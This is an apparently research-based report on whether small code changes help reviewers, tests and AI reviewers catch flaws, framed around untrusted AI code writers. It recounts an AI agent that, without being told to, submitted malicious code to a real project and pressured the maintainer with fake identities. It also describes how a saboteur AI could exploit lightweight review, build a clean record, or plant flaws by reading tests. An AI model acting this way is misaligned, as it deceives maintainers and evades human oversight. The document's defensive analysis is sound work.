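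In one version, the program pasted the user's text straight into a database command, so an attacker could type text that changed the command. Security textbooks regularly cover this flaw, called SQL injection, and 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found it. In the other version, the program accepted negative numbers where only positive ones made sense, and a user could benefit from entering one. Only 14 of 66 reviewers (21%) found that flaw. The paper's figure of "seven times more likely" is a ratio of odds. The share of reviewers who found the flaw was about three times as high for SQL injection.

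This gap can't be due to change size, because the two versions were almost the same length. Reviewers seem to have recognised the flaw associated with a famous attack and overlooked the other.

The researchers then told everyone that the change contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Thirteen more people found the SQL injection and seven more found the missing check on numbers. The remaining 60, or 41% of all participants, never found the flaw in their version. Some said they hadn't been thinking about security, and others lacked the knowledge to recognise the problem. A shorter diff might have helped the people who overlooked a detail, but it wouldn't have helped those who didn't know the code was dangerous.

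A later experiment with 150 participants varied the instructions given to reviewers, not the size of the change. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. If this is another odds ratio, the increase in the share of reviewers who found it would be smaller, though still large. Adding a security checklist, even one written for that particular change, gave no significant further improvement.

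Asking reviewers to think about security takes almost no effort and can be done for changes of any length. A team that treats an AI system as an untrusted code writer would presumably ask this for every change. It is unclear whether the effect would last through months of harmless changes.

### Flaws that depend on code outside the diff

Reviews in a real project give a better idea of what happens when a reviewer needs to know the rest of the program. In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) searched 404,878 reviews from Chromium OS, an operating system with more than 41 million lines of code. They collected 516 reviews that had caught a security flaw and 374 that had let one through, and compared the two groups.

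Reviewers were more likely to miss a flaw when the change was spread across more directories (folders of program files). Of the nine factors that mattered in the researchers' statistical model, this was the strongest predictor. By their reading, each additional directory multiplied the odds of catching the flaw by 0.76, which would lower a 50% chance to about 43%. They left the number of changed lines out of the model because it was so closely correlated with the number of directories. The size of a change therefore probably mattered, but the study can't separate the effect of its length from the effect of its spread.

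The kind of flaw made a large difference too:

| Kind of flaw | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 |
| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a block of memory | 65 | 17 |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 |
| Faulty control of who may do what | 8 | 58 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

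Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tended to catch flaws they could recognise from a few lines, and more often missed those they could find only by running the program or understanding much more of it. For example, a call to a dangerous function is visible on its own line, but if a program uses memory after releasing it, the release and the later use may be in different files, and each may look correct. The three patches in the Minnesota experiment had flaws of this kind.

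The figures in the table aren't catch rates, because the researchers collected the two groups in different ways. They found the successful reviews by searching comments for 105 keywords, such as "strcpy" (a dangerous function), "leak" and "race" (a common fault in programs that do several things at once). Flaws with well-known names were therefore more likely to enter the successful group, which probably exaggerates the contrast between the groups. Unfamiliar code may not explain every missed flaw, since many of Braz's participants overlooked missing input checks even though all the relevant code was on the screen.

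Another result supports the idea that knowing the surrounding code matters. Reviewers who had done a larger share of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a flaw in it, but those who had done many reviews across the whole project were slightly more likely to miss flaws. Paul and colleagues suggest fatigue, haste or a lack of specialist security skills as possible reasons. If experience helps mainly when it is with the same code, a short diff in an unfamiliar file could be harder to judge than a longer diff in a familiar one.

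Splitting a change can even leave code the reviewer needs out of the diff. In Baum's small change, a reviewer could find the swapped positions by comparing the call with the function, because the diff contained both. Suppose the author had submitted the function on Monday and the call on Tuesday. Tuesday's diff would be only a few lines long, and nothing in it would look wrong. To find the flaw, the reviewer would have to open another file and check which position comes first. This is a good reason to keep a function and its first use together, as SwitchDin's guidance recommends.

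### How well the results apply to sabotage

The flaws in these experiments imitate honest mistakes, such as a forgotten check or two inputs in the wrong order. A saboteur could choose a flaw that depends on code the reviewer is unlikely to open, and a short diff helps least with that kind of flaw. Small changes could therefore help reviewers less with sabotage than with honest mistakes, though none of the experiments measured this.

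The participants also knew they were in a study, and Baum's team told them to look for errors. Even the small change had three flaws in 31 lines. "I am rarely exposed to code that bad," one participant commented. Flawed changes are much rarer in real projects, and a reviewer who has approved hundreds of sound changes in a row may read the next less carefully than a volunteer who expects errors.

Baum's participants were probably better and more patient than average reviewers. Of the 92 people who submitted a review of the small change, only 50 completed the whole experiment, and those who dropped out had done worse on the small change. The researchers expect that a more typical group would have shown stronger effects.

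The lack of very small changes is a more serious gap for judging size-based review. Baum's 31 lines included unchanged context, so the edit itself was shorter, but it was still far longer than the one or two lines in several historical cases. The rise from 35% to 59% doesn't mean reviewers would find nearly everything in a two-line edit. Going from 31 lines to two saves far less reading than going from 490 to 31. In a two-line edit, most of what a reviewer could misunderstand is outside the diff, as it was when Debian's maintainer asked about two identical lines in OpenSSL.

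Information about a change's history may be more useful than its length when all the changes are fairly short. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) gave some of their 48 participants a tool that showed how experienced the change's author was and how many bugs the changed files had contained before. These participants found more flaws than those without the tool. Yu's team chose small and medium-sized changes so that people could finish in a reasonable time, and noted that this made size much less useful for predicting flaws. When the code writer is an AI, the history of the files may be a better guide than the writer's record, because a saboteur could behave well for a long time before acting.

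Reviewers increasingly work with AI systems, but no experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Baum's comparison using AI-assisted reviewers. According to *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), researchers have concentrated on how accurate the models are and how the tools perform in practice. For example, in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review*, Cihan (2025) asked two models to judge 492 short pieces of AI-written code. GPT-4o was right 68.5% of the time and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%. Both models are now well out of date, and the test used self-contained exercises, so the results are weak evidence about long diffs or code elsewhere in a large program.

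A field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar dealt more directly with the problem of unfamiliar code. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that lack of context was one of the main difficulties developers there had with reviews. The researchers built an assistant that searches for relevant information and uses it to review a change. Developers generally preferred getting the assistant's review at the start to asking it questions as they went, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The experiment recorded developers' preferences, so it doesn't show whether they caught more flaws. An assistant that reliably found the right code could help with flaws that a shorter diff doesn't reveal. If it could also read 490 lines as carefully as 31, small changes would lose some of their advantage.

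## AI-written changes: planted flaws and the scrutiny that small edits receive

Researchers have some evidence of the flaws that AI systems have put into code, and more about how people and AI reviewers treat AI-written changes. But they have seldom sorted these changes by the number of lines in the diff.

### What AI code writers have done

*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI reviewers caught 85% to 91% of 1,088 flaws that AI systems had been told to plant. Its main findings don't include edit size among the differences between missed and caught flaws.

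In July 2026, an AI system tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project although nobody had told it to. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new AI models, had set a computer security challenge for several AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in many steps without a person directing each one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent proposed the code to the project on GitHub and used fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused.

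The design of the test made this easier. AISI had given the agents access to the internet and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs, mistaken instructions also led an agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI found actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs. It doesn't know how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

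The maintainer's refusal shows that human review can stop malicious code from an AI system, but one case can't show how often it does. AISI also doesn't report the size of the proposed change. The pressure may have made the maintainer suspicious, and the same code might have had a better chance with a quieter approach. AISI warned that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

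Most flaws in AI-written code are probably accidents. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related pull requests that AI agents had sent to popular GitHub projects. An automatic scanner, run on the code before and after each change, found that 104 of the changes (15.4%) added at least one new warning. The most common warning was about text-matching patterns that run very slowly on certain inputs, which can let an attacker stall a program.

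A scanner's warnings aren't confirmed flaws, and a scanner misses flaws that its rules don't cover. Still, about one in seven of these security-related changes seems to have made security worse in some way. Maintainers rejected the change with the most warnings (109), but the median flagged change had three, and Rabbi and colleagues report that maintainers merged many of the flawed changes.

### How fast people merge AI-written changes

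If reviewers take small AI-written changes less seriously, they might merge them faster and more often. The largest study with figures on this is by Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*. It covers 33,596 pull requests that five AI agents sent to 2,807 GitHub projects, nearly all of them in 2025. The researchers confirmed by hand that 1,293 were related to security, then divided all the closed pull requests into three groups:

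| Words in the description | Security-related: merged | Other: merged | Median time to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 36 | 86.4% | 84.6% | Minutes for both |
| 36 to 69 | 86.3% | 84.1% | Minutes for both |
| Over 69 | 53.4% | 60.2% | 16.5 hours (security), 5.7 hours (other) |

Siddiq and colleagues call these groups small, medium and large pull requests, but they measured the length of the description, not the diff. They had no line counts for some of the pull requests. An author may write three paragraphs to explain a one-line edit, or just "Add tests" to describe 2,000 new lines. The study doesn't give merge rates or closing times by number of lines, so it can't show that small diffs get through review faster.

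Even the effect of description length may come from something else. OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of the pull requests, about 65%, and it wrote short descriptions. On security-related changes its median was 42 words, compared with 336 for GitHub's Copilot and 421 for Anthropic's Claude Code. The two groups with short descriptions probably consist mostly of Codex's work, which developers closed far faster than anything else:

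| Agent | Pull requests | Median time to close, security-related | Median time to close, other |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 18.3 hours | 12.9 hours |
| Devin | 4,827 | 23.8 hours | 7.7 hours |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 1.1 hours | 53 minutes |
| Claude Code | 459 | 5.1 hours | 1.7 hours |

Developers merged 86.6% of Codex's closed security-related pull requests, almost the same rate as for pull requests with short descriptions in general. The researchers warn against assuming that Codex's pull requests merge quickly everywhere. A single project supplied 8,913 of the pull requests, more than a quarter of the total, and 22 projects supplied half. The habits of a few maintainers could therefore explain much of the pattern.

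The time a pull request takes to close is also only a rough measure of how carefully it was reviewed. Developers start Codex directly from their own tools, and the person who asks for a change may also merge it. That person could read the code carefully before opening the pull request, then close it a minute later. A pull request that stays open for 16 hours may get only five minutes of review. For earlier pull requests, Kudrjavets and colleagues found no relationship between diff size and merge time.

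With those reservations, people seem to treat AI-written changes differently. AI-written changes unrelated to security closed in a median of about seven minutes, compared with 4.4 hours for comparable human-written ones from 198 of the same projects. But developers merged a smaller share of the AI-written changes (77.3%, compared with 83.5%), so the faster closing doesn't mean they accepted whatever the agents sent. Security-related changes by AI agents took longer to close, a median of 3.9 hours, and drew an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for the agents' other changes.

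The study reports the size of changes in lines only as averages. Rejected security-related changes averaged 2,720 lines and merged ones 1,873. Elsewhere, the study gives an average of 5,301 lines for security-related changes, which is hard to reconcile with those two figures, and 1,556 for other AI-written changes. Rabbi and colleagues had expected security changes to be "small but highly sensitive edits". Judging by these averages, the changes do not seem small, although a few enormous ones could have raised the averages, as happened with the Linux commits.

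Maintainers merge many AI-written changes without any written comment. *The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) examined 7,191 AI-written pull requests to popular Python projects and found that 5,015 (69.8%) had no comments. Codex wrote nearly all the closed pull requests that had no comments, and maintainers merged 95.7% of those.

Hasan and colleagues found almost no differences in the code that might explain why maintainers accepted some silent changes and rejected others. Accepted and rejected changes had similar effects on the code's complexity, its general quality and the number of security warnings from a scanner. For 98.5% of the silent changes, the number of warnings stayed the same, but it would also stay the same if a change removed one weakness and added another. The researchers did not compare silent changes by size, so it is unknown whether short diffs are more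 often silent.

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong may approve a change without comment, so a lack of comments doesn't prove that nobody read the code. Silent approval is common for human-written changes too. A better test would take changes from one agent and one project, sort them by number of lines changed, and record how long reviewers had the code open. It would also need some planted flaws to show whether the quick reviews missed more.

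### What an AI reviewer found in small and large changes

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, gives figures by diff size. It announces a service in which several AI agents examine a pull request, check one another's suspected problems and report those that remain. The figures come from Anthropic's own use of the service, which it sells, and nobody independent has confirmed them.

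| | Under 50 lines | Over 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with at least one finding | 31% | 84% |
| Average findings per change | 0.5 | 7.5 |

A large change was 2.7 times as likely as a small one to contain something worth reporting, but small changes had more findings per line. Small changes averaged 0.5 findings and were all under 50 lines, so they had more than 10 findings per 1,000 lines. Large changes averaged 7.5 findings and were all over 1,000 lines, so they had fewer than 7.5 per 1,000 lines. For instance, if the average lengths were 20 and 2,500 lines, the reviewer would have reported 25 problems per 1,000 lines in small changes and 3 in large ones.

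The average of 0.5 must include the changes without findings, because a change with findings has at least one. So the small changes with findings averaged about 1.6 (0.5 ÷ 0.31). The average of 7.5 for large changes may also include those without findings. If it doesn't, the average over all large changes is 6.3, which makes the difference per line bigger.

Small changes had more findings per line, which matches the rough estimate for Linux, but the evidence differs because Anthropic counted anything its reviewer reported before the merge. Many of those findings probably had nothing to do with security.

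Two things could distort the comparison. The service assigns more agents and a deeper read to large or complex changes, while trivial ones get "a lightweight pass". If the lighter pass misses more, small changes contain even more problems per line than the figures suggest. But the reviewer also sometimes reports flaws in code near the change. In one project, it found an old mistake that was silently deleting stored encryption keys, in code that the pull request happened to touch. Such findings make short diffs look worse, because the count includes the flaw but not the lines around it.

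Anthropic's engineers marked less than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect. This suggests that false alarms are rare, if engineers reliably mark them, but it doesn't give a catch rate because nobody knows how many flaws the reviewer missed.

Anthropic also describes a one-line change to a live service that looked routine and would normally have been approved quickly. The reviewer marked it as critical because it would have broken authentication. The engineer fixed it before the merge and said they wouldn't have caught it alone. Anthropic doesn't say whether the change would have locked people out or let the wrong people in, or whether the reviewer had given it the lightweight pass.

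Companies choose good stories for their announcements, and one story can't show how often one-line changes are dangerous. But if Anthropic's small changes are typical, a team that merged every change under 50 lines unread would merge a reportable problem in about 31% of them. The lightweight pass also creates a gap in scrutiny that an untrusted code writer could use for sabotage. Anthropic doesn't define "trivial", and it mentions complexity as well as size, so the gap may not follow line counts closely.

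### Meta's rules for merging without a human reviewer

Some companies have gone further and let certain changes merge with no human review. In November 2022, Meta (2022) wrote that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception" at the company. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR that had by then merged more than 331,000 changes, some without any person reading them.

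Meta built RADAR because AI agents were producing more code than its engineers could review. Over one year, the average change that a person merged roughly doubled in length, and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together these imply about three times as many lines per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

An AI-written change normally has to pass three checks. The first excludes certain kinds of code, such as open-source code and code that falls under financial reporting law. The second uses the Diff Risk Score, a model's prediction of how likely a change is to do harm, mainly by causing a failure in a live service. Meta ranks changes by this score, so a threshold of P20 admits only the 20% with the lowest predicted risk. In the third, an AI reviewer reads the code and approves the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and it finds no sign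 of risk, such as a bug or a security flaw.

The threshold depends on who or what wrote the change:

| Source of the change | Usual risk threshold | Does AI read each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Program that applies a fixed rewriting rule | None | No |
| AI agent with approved instructions and a good record | Lowest-risk 50% | Yes |
| Other AI agents | Lowest-risk 20% | Yes |
| Human author | Lowest-risk 5% | Yes |

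Adams and colleagues give no maximum number of lines. They don't list the inputs to the risk score, so size may play a part there, as it does in many models that predict defects. The AI reviewer treats large structural changes and changes that take a lot of effort to review as risky, which favours small edits. But it can also approve a long diff that only reorganises code or removes unused code. The engineers present this as an advantage over simpler rules, and it probably is one for accidental flaws.

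A small edit that changes what a program does can still be merged without human review if the AI reviewer judges it correct and low in risk. The safety of an edit like the one to the concert hall's age check therefore depends on whether the AI reviewer understands its effect, which may require reading code elsewhere in the program.

Automated sources with a good record also get a much looser threshold than people do. This makes sense for Meta's purposes, because each set of instructions covers one narrow job, such as removing unused code. The record must cover 60 days with no failures in live services, and Meta limits how many changes each set of instructions can merge in a day. A person can still reject an approved AI-written change during a delay before the merge. But a saboteur could behave well for 60 days, and Jia Tan behaved well for far longer. Adams and colleagues don't name the models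 that write and review the code. If the two were copies of one model, whatever made the writer untrustworthy might affect the reviewer too.

### How well the risk score separates safe changes

The changes that RADAR reviewed caused failures in live services at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and engineers undid them at a third of the rate. But RADAR selects changes that Meta already expects to be safe, so they should cause fewer failures whether or not anyone reviews them. Suppose a million ordinary changes cause 500 failures and a million low-risk changes cause 10 without human review. Human review might have prevented none of those 10 failures or nine of them, and the comparison with ordinary changes can't show which.

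Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. They also report that the median time to close fell by over 330%, but a time can't fall by more than 100%. They may mean that changes reviewed by people took more than four times as long to close.

An earlier presentation gives a better idea of how well such a score works. Meta sometimes holds back risky changes during sensitive periods, and Abrei (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment*, reports how many severe incidents its basic risk model would have stopped:

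| Changes held back | Severe incidents those changes caused |
|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% |

The score is clearly useful, since changes in the riskier half were about five and a half times as likely to cause a severe incident as those in the safer half. But the safer half, which a P50 threshold would let through to the next check, still caused 15.4% of the severe incidents. Meta's current score may be better. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause failures, about twice what the basic model caught.

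The score is poorly suited to detecting sabotage because it mainly predicts failures in live services, and a backdoor that works quietly doesn't cause one. A model that learns from past failures would treat an undiscovered backdoor as a harmless change, and might then rate similar changes as safe. Making the score better at predicting accidental failures would not fix this.

### A rule that looks at content and uses size only as a ceiling

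Vercel, a company that hosts websites, sorts code changes by what they affect. Its *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository that holds the company's marketing site, sign-up pages and other products, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. A language model reads each pull request's diff, title and description and labels it high or low risk. Changes to authentication, payments, security, infrastructure or data integrity count as high risk and go to a person. Changes to styling, tests or documentation count as low risk, and an AI agent can approve them.

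A pull request that touches 100 or more files always goes to a human reviewer. Below that threshold, size does not determine whether a person reviews the change, and no change is small enough to skip the check. A one-line edit to the login code needs a human reviewer, while a new colour scheme across 60 files may not. Of the published rules, this one relies least on size.

Vercel defends the rule by first pointing to how poor its human reviews had been. Before the change, people approved more than half of pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that mandatory review was "already theater". Once low-risk changes stopped needing approval, each reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to about five. Reviewers then raised security concerns in 27.2% of high-risk pull requests, up from 6.3%. Vercel also reports that reviews of small high-risk diffs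 in particular became more thorough.

That last result is a serious argument for letting some changes through. Reviewers have limited time, and a team may catch more flaws by reading half the changes well than by reading all of them badly. But the figures are Vercel's own, and reviewers still approved high-risk changes without real scrutiny 11.9% of the time, down only slightly from 12.4%.

The company also tested whether skipping review did any harm. Engineers later undid none of the 671 low-risk changes that had skipped review and two of the 513 that people had reviewed. This comparison is fairer than Meta's because both groups were labeled low-risk. It is still imperfect because engineers could ask for a review, and they may have done so more often when they had doubts about a change.

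Vercel calculates that, with zero out of 671, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. If the agent merges 58% of 400 pull requests a week, that is about 12,000 a year, and 0.6% of them would be about 70 bad changes. The count also includes only problems that somebody noticed, so a study like this would have counted the main xz backdoor as a success until somebody reported it.

The labels can also be wrong. The model marks 92% of security-related pull requests as high risk, so about one in twelve could merge without human review. It also chooses the low-risk label when it finds no evidence of risk in the diff. That is reasonable for a colour change, but the evidence that a small edit is harmful is often elsewhere in the program, as with the withdrawal fee in the bank example. A rule based on content doesn't assume that short edits are safe, but it can still miss harmful ones if it judges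 content from the diff alone.

Cost helps explain why companies sort changes before reviewing them. Vercel pays about $51 a week for its labels. Anthropic's deeper reviews average $15 to $25 each, so reviewing all 400 weekly pull requests that way would cost $6,000 to $10,000. A team could spend part of the difference on having people read a random sample of automatically approved changes in full, along with the code they affect. The team would learn how often the labels are wrong and, by sampling short and long diffs separately, whether size affects the error rate.

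## Tests and other checks: what notices a small change

A change that merges without a human reviewer usually still has to pass the project's automatic tests. A test runs part of the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. The same tests can run on a change of two lines or two thousand, so good tests could partly make up for a reviewer who skims small edits. Mutation testing measures how often tests detect very small edits.

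### Mutation testing, step by step

A mutation tool changes the program at one point to produce a mutant, then runs the tests. The tests detect the mutant if at least one of them fails, and otherwise miss it. The tool repeats this with other mutants and counts the misses.

Suppose a library charges two dollars a day for a late book, up to a maximum of 20 dollars:

```
def late_fee(days):
    fee = days * 2
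    if fee > 20:
        fee = 20
    return fee
```

The library has two tests. One checks that two days cost 4 dollars, and the other checks that 30 days cost 20 dollars. Here is how they do on four mutants:

| Mutant | Fee for 2 days | Fee for 30 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fee > 20` becomes `fee < 20` | 20 | 60 | Both tests fail |
| `fee = 20` deleted | 4 | 60 | Second test fails |
| `days * 2` becomes `days + 2` | 4 | 20 | Both tests pass |
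| `fee > 20` becomes `fee >= 20` | 4 | 20 | Both tests pass |

With the third mutant, someone five days late pays 7 dollars instead of 10. The first test misses this because 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, and the second misses it because the fee reaches the maximum with or without the error. A third test, for five days, would detect it.

No test can detect the fourth mutant, because it differs from the original only when the fee is exactly 20 dollars, and then it replaces 20 with 20. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count, so the library's tests detected two of the three real changes. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can identify every equivalent mutant, but according to *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026), industrial experience suggests that this isn't the main obstacle to using mutation testing.

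The 30-day test alone runs every line of the function, so the library could report 100% code coverage (the share of lines that tests run) and still charge the wrong fee.

### How often tests miss mutants

Google makes mutants when an engineer sends a change for review. Its system mutates only changed lines that some test already runs, with at most one mutant per line. It skips code where engineers find mutants pointless, such as log messages. The author and reviewers then see some of the mutants that the tests missed. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that tests missed 12.5% of 16.9 million mutants from 776,740 changes. The rate was 14.7% for altered comparisons, such as `>` changed to `>=`, and 12.7% for deleted statements.

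The share of small edits at Google that would escape the tests could be higher or lower than one in eight. Google left out lines that no test runs, where the tests would have missed every mutant, and filtered out some code that engineers rarely test. Both choices lower the measured rate. But some of the missed mutants were probably equivalent, which raises it.

Facebook found a much higher rate of missed mutants, using mutants modelled mostly on real bugs. In *What It Would Take to Use Mutation Testing in Industry*, Beller, Wong and colleagues (2020) made 15,493 mutants, for example by removing a check for a missing value. The tests missed about 60% to 70% of most kinds. The researchers warn against comparing rates between companies, because weak tests make any mutant look hard to detect. Facebook also seems to have included mutants on lines that no test ran. When the researchers showed 26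 developers one missed mutant each, 22 agreed that it exposed a gap in the tests, and nearly half were willing to add a test.

Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, later had a language model write mutants that imitated privacy bugs. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, report these counts:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Mutants written | 31,677 |
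| Compiled and passed all existing tests | 9,095 |
| Of those, judged by a model to behave differently from the original | 4,660 |
| New tests that detect such mutants | 571 |

The 9,095 mutants are 29% of the total, but this isn't a rate of missed mutants like Google's, because many of the others may have failed to compile and the system stopped working on a piece of code once it had one mutant that passed. The most useful result is that 277 of the 571 new tests ran no line that the old tests hadn't already run, so a team that judged tests by coverage alone would have thrown away nearly half of them.

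Mutants are useful only if tests that detect them also detect real bugs. Google's researchers examined this in *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021), using 1,502 high-priority bugs that developers had fixed. They mutated the lines each fix affected, before and after the fix. For 70% of the bugs, the old tests missed at least one mutant that the tests added with the fix caught. If an engineer had seen that mutant earlier and written a test for it, the test might have exposed the bug too.

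The researchers read 50 of the bugs without such a mutant and found that no obvious kind of mutation would have helped for 23 of them. Some were subtle changes to settings, and others came from a wrong specification that the program followed correctly. Tests can't be expected to detect even a one-line edit if nobody thought to specify its effect.

### Flaws chosen with the tests in view

A mutation tool changes code without trying to avoid the tests, but an untrusted code writer can usually read them, because projects tend to keep tests beside the code. Kiele, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, measured how much this matters. They used 542 short programming exercises, each with a few ordinary tests and a much larger set that the mutant's author didn't see. The table gives the share of mutants that passed the ordinary tests but failed the larger set:

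| Author of the mutants | First 164 exercises | Other 378 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Tool with fixed rules | 4.4% | 5.7% |
| Language models that had not seen the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| Language models that had seen the tests | 87.7% | 79.1% |

These exercises had only about three to eight ordinary tests each, so the rates would probably be lower in a well-tested program. But the gap is large enough that Google's 12.5% can't serve as an estimate for sabotage. A team could hide some tests from the code writer and run them on the changes it submits. The study doesn't show how well this would work, because it counted only mutants that the unseen tests detected.

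Tests written by AI systems can make matters worse. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) took 145 past pull requests from three scientific software projects and added faults that the existing tests missed. They then had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, only 2.4% to 4.8% of the new tests revealed the fault, while 8% to 17% treated the faulty behaviour as correct.

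In the library example, a model given `days + 2` might write a test requiring a fee of 7 dollars for five days. The test passes and looks like extra protection. When someone later corrects the fee to 10 dollars, the test fails, and the correction looks like the mistake. Charoosaei and colleagues found that 83% to 91% of such tests still enforced their faults after later changes to the projects. The study did not involve deliberate sabotage, but a saboteur could write such a test on purpose. Someone else should therefore work out the expected results for an untrusted code writer's change, using the library's published fees rather than its code.

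### Comparing the old and new versions

Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and reports where the results differ, so nobody has to work out the right answers in advance. Running the original `late_fee` and a new version that uses `days + 2` on every delay from 0 to 30 days gives different fees in 17 of the 31 cases. The comparison doesn't show which version is right, so someone still has to separate the intended differences from the mistakes.

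*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta tries on code changes a model has flagged as high risk. A language model writes tests that pass on the old version of the code, and the system looks for those that fail on the new one. One method starts from the assumption that the change is faulty, and it found a difference in 4.0% of changes. A second method first infers what the author was trying to do and how it might go wrong, and it found a difference in 7.9%.

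Most differences are harmless. In autumn 2025, the researchers filtered the results and asked engineers about 41 differences. Eight were real bugs, four of which would have caused severe failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, partly because they received a description of the changed behaviour in plain words and were asked whether it was expected.

That question works because the author is honest. An untrusted code writer that had planted the flaw would answer that the difference was intended, so somebody else has to answer. The second method also relies on the title and summary of the change, which the author writes. An author's description can still help if it makes a claim that a computer can check. Meta, for example, treats any change in behaviour as suspicious when the author says they only reorganised code.

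A commit that claims to fix a typo should also leave the program's behaviour unchanged, so testers can compare the versions before and after it. That comparison might still have missed the PHP backdoor, because ordinary requests wouldn't have contained the word that triggered it. It also can't help much with new features, which have no old behaviour to match. Comparing speed as well as results catches more, such as the slow logins that exposed the xz backdoor.

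### Scanning the code and trying strange inputs

Static analysis looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. It usually takes little computing time, so a team can run it on every change. In the "goto fail" case, a tool that flagged unreachable code would have pointed to the lines after the extra jump. The main drawback is false alarms. Reporting only the warnings that a change adds leaves fewer to review, but engineers still have to judge each one and can get it wrong. Debian's maintainer created a serious flaw by trying to silence a tool's warning.

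Static analysis misses flaws that match none of its rules. It would not flag `days + 2`, for example, unless its rules covered how the library sets its fees. An author can also write code to avoid a known warning, as the intruder did with the extra parentheses in Linux in 2003.

Fuzzing, which OSS-Fuzz does, runs code on unusual inputs. It detects crashes and memory errors, including the use-after-free flaws that reviewers at Chromium OS often missed. Fuzzing takes more computing time than static analysis, and somebody usually has to write a small program that passes the inputs to the code.

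A fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss a wrong late fee, because the program keeps running. Comparing the old and new versions' outputs on the same inputs would reveal it. Neither approach is likely to trigger a backdoor that requires a secret key, since random inputs have almost no chance of matching the key. Anyone who can change a fuzzer's settings can also weaken it, as Jia Tan did by asking Google to stop testing one feature of xz.

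### Owners for sensitive files and a second reviewer

A team can protect those settings by assigning owners to particular files or folders, so that no change there can merge until an owner approves it. Code-hosting sites such as GitHub can enforce this rule automatically. It applies to a one-character edit to the login code just as it does to a complete rewrite.

In the Chromium OS results, people who had done more of a file's earlier reviews were more likely to catch a flaw in it, which gives some reason to expect owners to do better than other reviewers. It makes sense to assign owners to settings files and lists of libraries, because tests often reveal little about them. The list of owners should have an owner too, because otherwise an author could remove a file's protection before editing it.

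The rule delays changes when an owner is busy or away, and it depends on somebody having predicted which files matter. In the bank example, the withdrawal check might have an owner, but an edit to the fee code in another file could cause the same negative balance. An owner can also be the saboteur, as Jia Tan was at xz.

Requiring two reviewers besides the author protects against a single dishonest or careless person. Two other people would then have had to approve Jia Tan's Landlock change, though both might have missed the full stop.

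Adding a second reviewer helps less when both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, as reviewers usually do. If each catches half of all flaws and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. But suppose half the flaws are easy, with a 90% chance that a reviewer catches each one, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. One reviewer still catches 50% on average, but two catch only 59% and take twice as much time. They catch 99% of the easy flaws but only 19% of the hard ones, which are the kind a saboteur would choose.

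A second reviewer adds more when they know something the first doesn't, for instance because they ran the program while the first read the code. They should also give their opinion before seeing the first reviewer's, so that an early approval doesn't influence them. Two copies of the same AI model may share the same blind spots, so using both may add little even if each has a high catch rate.

### Reproducible builds

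Even if the reviewed source code passes all these checks, users can receive a different program. Building turns source code into the file that people install, and somebody who controls the computer that does this could insert a flaw during this step.

Outsiders can't easily check an ordinary build by repeating it, because two honest builds often differ in details such as the date or the name of a folder on the builder's computer. Developers make a build reproducible by removing these variations, so that the same source and tools always produce an identical file. Several people can then build the program separately and compare short fingerprints of their files. Even a one-character difference changes the fingerprint.

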